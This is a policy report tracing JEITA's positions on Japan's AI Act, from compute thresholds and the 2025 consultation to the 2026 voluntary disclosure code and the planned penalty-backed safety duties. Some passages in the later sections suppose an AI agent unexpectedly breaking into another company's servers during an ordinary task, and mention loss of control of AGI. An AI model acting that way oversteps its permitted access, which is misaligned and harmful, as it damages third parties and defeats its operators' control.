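JEITA wanted compatibility, so it disagreed with some of its allies over training compute thresholds. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and some governments have used it to decide which models need closer supervision. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations have extra duties, including evaluating the model and reporting incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report to the government on certain models above 10²⁶ operations. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the EU threshold but not the US one.

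The study group doubted whether size was the right measure, because some smaller models also performed very well. JEITA replied that Japan should consider measures such as training compute in line with other countries, and only then define which AI to regulate. If Japan used a separate measure, companies would have to do another calculation and might get a different answer in each market. JEITA did not claim that compute accurately measured danger.

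The AI Governance Association agreed with the study group that size does not necessarily determine performance. It warned that a size threshold could miss high-risk cases, and wanted any regulation to consider factors such as a model's use and the confidentiality of its training data. NEC, a JEITA member, said that rules protecting important rights should not depend on an AI system's size or number of users.

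The doubts about size are stronger where the harm comes from a particular use, and JEITA's proposal for safety evaluation also sorted AI by use. Compute is more helpful for deciding which general-purpose models to examine before anyone knows all their uses, because a developer can calculate it in advance. Matching other countries' rules is also risky because those rules can change. The US government revoked its order on 20 January 2025, three days before the consultation closed. Officials noted JEITA's comment, the study group left the question open, and the Act contains no threshold.

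### How officials replied

JEITA's name is on 34 entries in the consultation record, four of them shared with other organisations or individuals.

| Officials' reply | Entries | Subject |
|---|---:|---|
| Accepted as proposed | 1 | AI's contribution to science and human creativity |
| Promised a revision in light of a group of comments | 3 | Disclosure (two entries); telling users about AI's risks |
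| Noted for future policy work | 28 | Most of JEITA's requests |
| Simply noted | 1 | The inflexibility of laws with penalties |
| Noted, with reasons for keeping the text | 1 | Whether judging AI's safety is "desirable" |

The three group replies are weak evidence that JEITA succeeded. In the entry on users, JEITA wanted companies to make clear that an AI service might produce false or biased results. The study group responded with a general sentence about retraining and AI literacy, which was closer to what the consumer advisers and one individual had requested. According to the minutes of the 4 February 2025 joint meeting, the secretariat told members that the revisions as a whole did not change the report's substance.

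The final report and the Act contain much of what JEITA wanted. But the study group had put most of it in the December draft before JEITA commented, including coverage of foreign firms, affordable rules for start-ups, respect for trade secrets and limits on information sharing. Other organisations asked for many of the same things. The Act's lack of compulsory certification is also weak evidence of JEITA's influence, because the government had decided against detailed duties on companies altogether. JEITA or its members may have influenced the draft through earlier contacts, but comments on the finished draft cannot show that.

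Better evidence would be a passage that the study group added to the draft after JEITA alone requested it. The words about science and creativity are the only clear case.

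## JEITA after the Act passed, and the 2026 plan for penalties

JEITA appears to have published no statement of its own when parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025. On 11 June, it had two chances to comment, when it issued its annual report and presented a new chairperson to the press.

JEITA's *Fiscal 2024 Business Report* (2025) covers the year to March 2025, so its summary of AI work does not mention the Act's passage. According to the summary, JEITA asked all its members for opinions when preparing its comments for the January 2025 consultation. A project team for promoting AI and similar technologies apparently handled this work, not the legal board. JEITA also planned to publish an "AI Policy" and use it to unify its positions and its responses to legislation. This made sense because several of its boards were writing about AI.

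The new chairperson, Kei Uruma of Mitsubishi Electric, announced the policy at the press conference. According to JEITA's *Kei Uruma Becomes New Chairperson* (2025), he said industry should help make the rules for technologies such as generative AI and build governance that emphasises ethics and transparency. JEITA's summary of the speech does not mention the Act, although most of it had taken effect a week earlier. But the summary may omit some of his remarks, and it does not cover reporters' questions.

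The Business Software Alliance, a trade body for the enterprise software industry worldwide, congratulated the government two days after the Act passed. BSA (2025) praised the law's focus on AI adoption and said that countries needed a strategy for using AI in other industries. JEITA had made much the same argument for years and could easily have welcomed the Act on the same grounds, but its silence is not evidence of approval or disappointment.

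### What JEITA asked for once the Act was in force

The whole Act was in force by 1 September 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's overview (2025). In January 2026 JEITA published two papers that cited the Act, one to ask for public investment and the other to argue against heavy disclosure rules.

In JEITA's *Strengthening the Competitiveness of the IT and Electronics Industry* (2026), the Technical Strategy Board asked the government on 20 January to lead investment in domestic computing power and to support small language models, AI for particular industries and AI for robots. The board wanted Japan to develop its own basic AI technology under the Act and avoid relying too much on foreign tools. It also proposed a "Japan AI Space", a platform where companies could connect their AI systems and learn from one another's data while each kept control of its own.

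The board said less about regulation. It wanted Japan to keep working for internationally consistent AI rules, centred on the Hiroshima Process, and to make domestic law more compatible with the use of AI, but it did not name any law that needed changing. Its list of the period's challenges included the need for "guardrails" where existing law was silent or unclear, a problem JEITA had acknowledged in March 2025.

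The board proposed a continually updated database of typical AI risks, shared by companies, researchers and the government, and technology for tracing the cause of a problem quickly. The database's usefulness would depend on companies reporting incidents that they may prefer to keep to themselves. The board did not discuss whether reporting should be compulsory.

The legal board had written to the government two weeks earlier, in JEITA's *Opinions on the Intellectual Property Promotion Plan 2026* (2026). It objected to a change in the guidelines that the government had issued under the Act in December 2025. The guidelines ask AI businesses to be able to explain their use of training data within reasonable limits, and the change was to a footnote on what this meant:

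- In the original draft, the footnote advised taking care not to demand disclosure or impose an "excessively heavy burden", with regard for trade secrets and intellectual property.
- In the final version, businesses should preferably respond as far as possible when someone asks them to disclose training data. Even if the data is a trade secret, or technical limits make it hard to link an output to particular data, they should first consider and discuss the request sincerely.

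JEITA supported the direction of the original footnote, which would have let a company cite trade secrets as a reason for others not to press it. The final footnote creates no enforceable duty to disclose, but under it a company should first discuss the request, even when trade secrets are involved.

JEITA also opposed any suggestion that developers must in practice sign contracts and pay for uses that copyright law allows without permission, including most machine learning. As in the 2025 consultation, it wanted the government to start from existing law and official interpretations of that law. It again asked ministries to combine their separate guidelines and checklists on AI and intellectual property into one document.

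### A voluntary code that could still be costly

The legal board's larger concern was the government's planned code on generative AI, intellectual property and transparency. Under the code's "comply or explain" approach, a company either follows each principle or explains why it does not. JEITA warned that the code would affect a very wide range of Japanese developers and providers, and that it could defeat the Act's purpose of promoting the use of AI if it became too burdensome.

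This argument relies on only part of the Act. The Cabinet Office's overview also lists transparency among the Act's basic principles, to ensure that people develop and use AI properly. Rights holders can therefore cite the Act too, and it does not settle how much disclosure is too much.

The dispute also complicates JEITA's general preference for soft law. A company that ignores a voluntary code pays no fine, but it may still have to publish an explanation, answer rights holders' questions and risk harm to its reputation. The Japan Association of New Economy raised similar concerns on 26 January 2026. It asked which article of the Act the code was based on and what would count as an adequate explanation for not complying. It also wanted listed companies to be allowed to use their existing corporate reports instead of a new format.

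The government's expert panel, which had received JEITA's paper in April, approved a draft of the code on 18 August 2026, according to *Shimbun Akahata*'s *Generative AI Regulation Gutted* (2026). The draft covers Japanese and foreign businesses but has no legal force and no penalties. *Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, criticised it for neglecting rights holders. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* reports that the draft urges businesses to disclose how they collect training data. The draft takes the soft-law form JEITA preferred, but whether its members find the burden acceptable will depend on how much detail rights holders can obtain.

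### The November 2026 plan

The government kept the code voluntary but began planning enforceable duties for a different set of risks. On 28 October 2026, a seven-person working group started reviewing the Act under the clause that requires the government to examine how the law is working. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi confirmed the review at an international meeting on 9 November.

The fullest accounts of the group's papers come from Nihon Jiji Shimbun, a small online outlet unconnected with the news agency Jiji Press. Its first article, *AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties* (2026), lists the group's members. They include law professors, lawyers, the head of ABEJA and Miho Naganuma, who again represents Keidanren. JEITA is not on the list. On 11 November the group heard from six companies (NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic Japan, Google and OpenAI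 Japan), but not from JEITA. It is unclear whether JEITA has taken a position on the plan.

At that meeting, officials divided AI systems into those above and below a certain level of performance, and risks into a few specified ones and the rest. They saw a strong need for new law only where a system above that level posed a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with everything else.

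The group gave more detail in a draft outline on 18 November. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's article *Outline for AI Act Review Limits Penalties* (2026), the specified risks are those that could seriously disrupt society, such as the use of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or unexpected behaviour by an AI system.

The new duties would fall on companies whose AI services could play a central part in such harm. The group would consider leaving out services whose design makes them low-risk, such as those built for one specialised purpose. It was also wary of placing the same duties on a company that merely builds another provider's AI into its own product, if the law already requires that provider to make the AI safe. The duties would also cover foreign services if people in Japan used them "to a certain extent".

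Providers would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information. The safety measures would include making AI systems refuse questions about how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and preventing them from unexpectedly breaking into another company's servers, according to IT Home's *Japan Plans to Revise AI Law* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo.

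Suppose a provider's chatbot keeps giving users working instructions for attacking a company's network. Under the procedure Kyodo reported, the government would first recommend better safeguards. If the provider ignored the recommendation, the government could order it to act, and the provider would face a penalty if it still refused. The working group called this penalty "indirect" because it would punish disobedience, not the development or use of AI. A company could also face a penalty for failing to report when required. The amendment would not penalize people who merely use AI, though other laws would still apply to them.

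The plan would also expand the role of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which already evaluates the safety of AI models.

### Why the government wants stronger powers

The group argued that the danger of serious harm from AI had grown in 2026, and pointed out that the EU and California already imposed duties on developers and providers. Another reason was that some companies had refused to cooperate with the government's investigations under Article 16 of the Act. The group did not name the companies or describe the investigations.

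One member of the group noted that Article 16 is also limited because it presupposes that harm has already happened, and asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was only likely. Another member pointed out that sector laws mostly regulate uses of AI, so they do not cover a model while a company is developing or testing it.

The companies at the hearing disagreed about how much to regulate. Anthropic supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, saying voluntary efforts were insufficient. Google warned against rigid regulation and pre-release duties, and wanted any incident reporting to cover only cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions asked the government to limit reports to what was necessary and to make the rules equally effective for services run from abroad.

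The government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government intends to finalise the bill early and submit it to parliament, so the duties are not yet law. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reported fines of up to 100 million yen, prison terms of up to a year and submission in the 2027 ordinary session. These details need confirmation, because the article gives no source for the size of the penalties and the 18 November outline set none.

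### The plan compared with JEITA's 2025 conditions

The table compares the plan with what JEITA requested in January 2025. JEITA did not make this comparison, and its views may have changed since.

| JEITA's request in January 2025 | The November 2026 plan | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Use existing law first and legislate for gaps | New duties only for advanced AI and specified severe risks | Mostly |
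| Explain why voluntary efforts are not enough | Some companies refused to cooperate with investigations | Partly |
| Cover foreign companies | Covers foreign services used to a certain extent in Japan | Yes, if Japan can enforce it |
| Place disclosure duties on whoever holds the information | Focuses on the upstream provider | Mostly |
| Protect trade secrets | Promises to consider protection for sensitive information | Mostly |
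| Let companies report incidents to a single desk | Aims to avoid duplicate reports under other laws | Partly |
| Match other countries' rules and consider training compute | Aims for consistency but sets no measure | Unclear |
| Make statutory requirements precise | Recognises the need for clear criteria but leaves them open | Not yet |

JEITA's position and the 2026 plan match most closely on which risks justify a new law. In 2025, JEITA suggested that any legislation should focus on new risks such as loss of control of AGI. The plan covers unexpected behaviour by AI systems, a related problem that does not depend on AGI. This would include an AI agent that breaks into a server while carrying out an ordinary task.

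Cyberattacks fit JEITA's test less clearly, because existing criminal law already applies to people who attack computer systems. But officials said that existing sector laws did not impose the necessary duties on companies that offer the AI. Many individuals had made the same point in the 2025 consultation. JEITA's test allows such duties only if "existing law" means law that makes the harm less likely, as well as law that punishes the offender afterwards.

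The group's evidence on voluntary efforts supports some duties better than others. If companies refuse to answer questions, the government has a good case for making them answer. But a refusal does not show that a company's safeguards are poor, so it is a weaker reason to require safety measures by law. To meet JEITA's condition fully, the government would need to show that voluntary safeguards had failed or were likely to fail. Anthropic's testimony helps with this because the company would probably have to follow the rules itself.

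Penalties would be the most visible change from the current Act, but JEITA never ruled them out. The indirect approach partly addresses its complaint that such laws adapt slowly, since officials could change their recommendations as the technology changes without parliament amending the statute. But a company may not know exactly what the government considers adequate until it receives a recommendation, which makes JEITA's other request, for precise statutory requirements, harder to satisfy.

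The missing thresholds matter more for JEITA's members. The integrator in the hospital example would probably escape the new duties because the tool only summarises patient records. But a member that trains a general-purpose model cannot tell whether its model is powerful enough to be covered, or how many users in Japan would bring it within the law.

JEITA wanted Japan to follow other countries on training compute, but Japan would still have to choose which ones to follow. The working group's papers showed that California and some other US states use a threshold ten times higher than the EU's. One member said that the compute needed would fall over time and that Japan should also measure what models can do. Measuring this would probably identify dangerous models better, but a separate Japanese test could create the duplicate work that JEITA wanted to avoid.

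The remaining difficulty with foreign companies is enforcement. Members of the working group worried that domestic companies would carry most of the burden if Japan could not enforce the law abroad. A penalty threatens a company with staff and assets in Japan more than one that serves Japanese users entirely from overseas. IT Home's *Japan Considers Penalties for Frontier AI* (2026), another summary of Kyodo's reporting, identified protecting Japanese users of American models as an unresolved problem.
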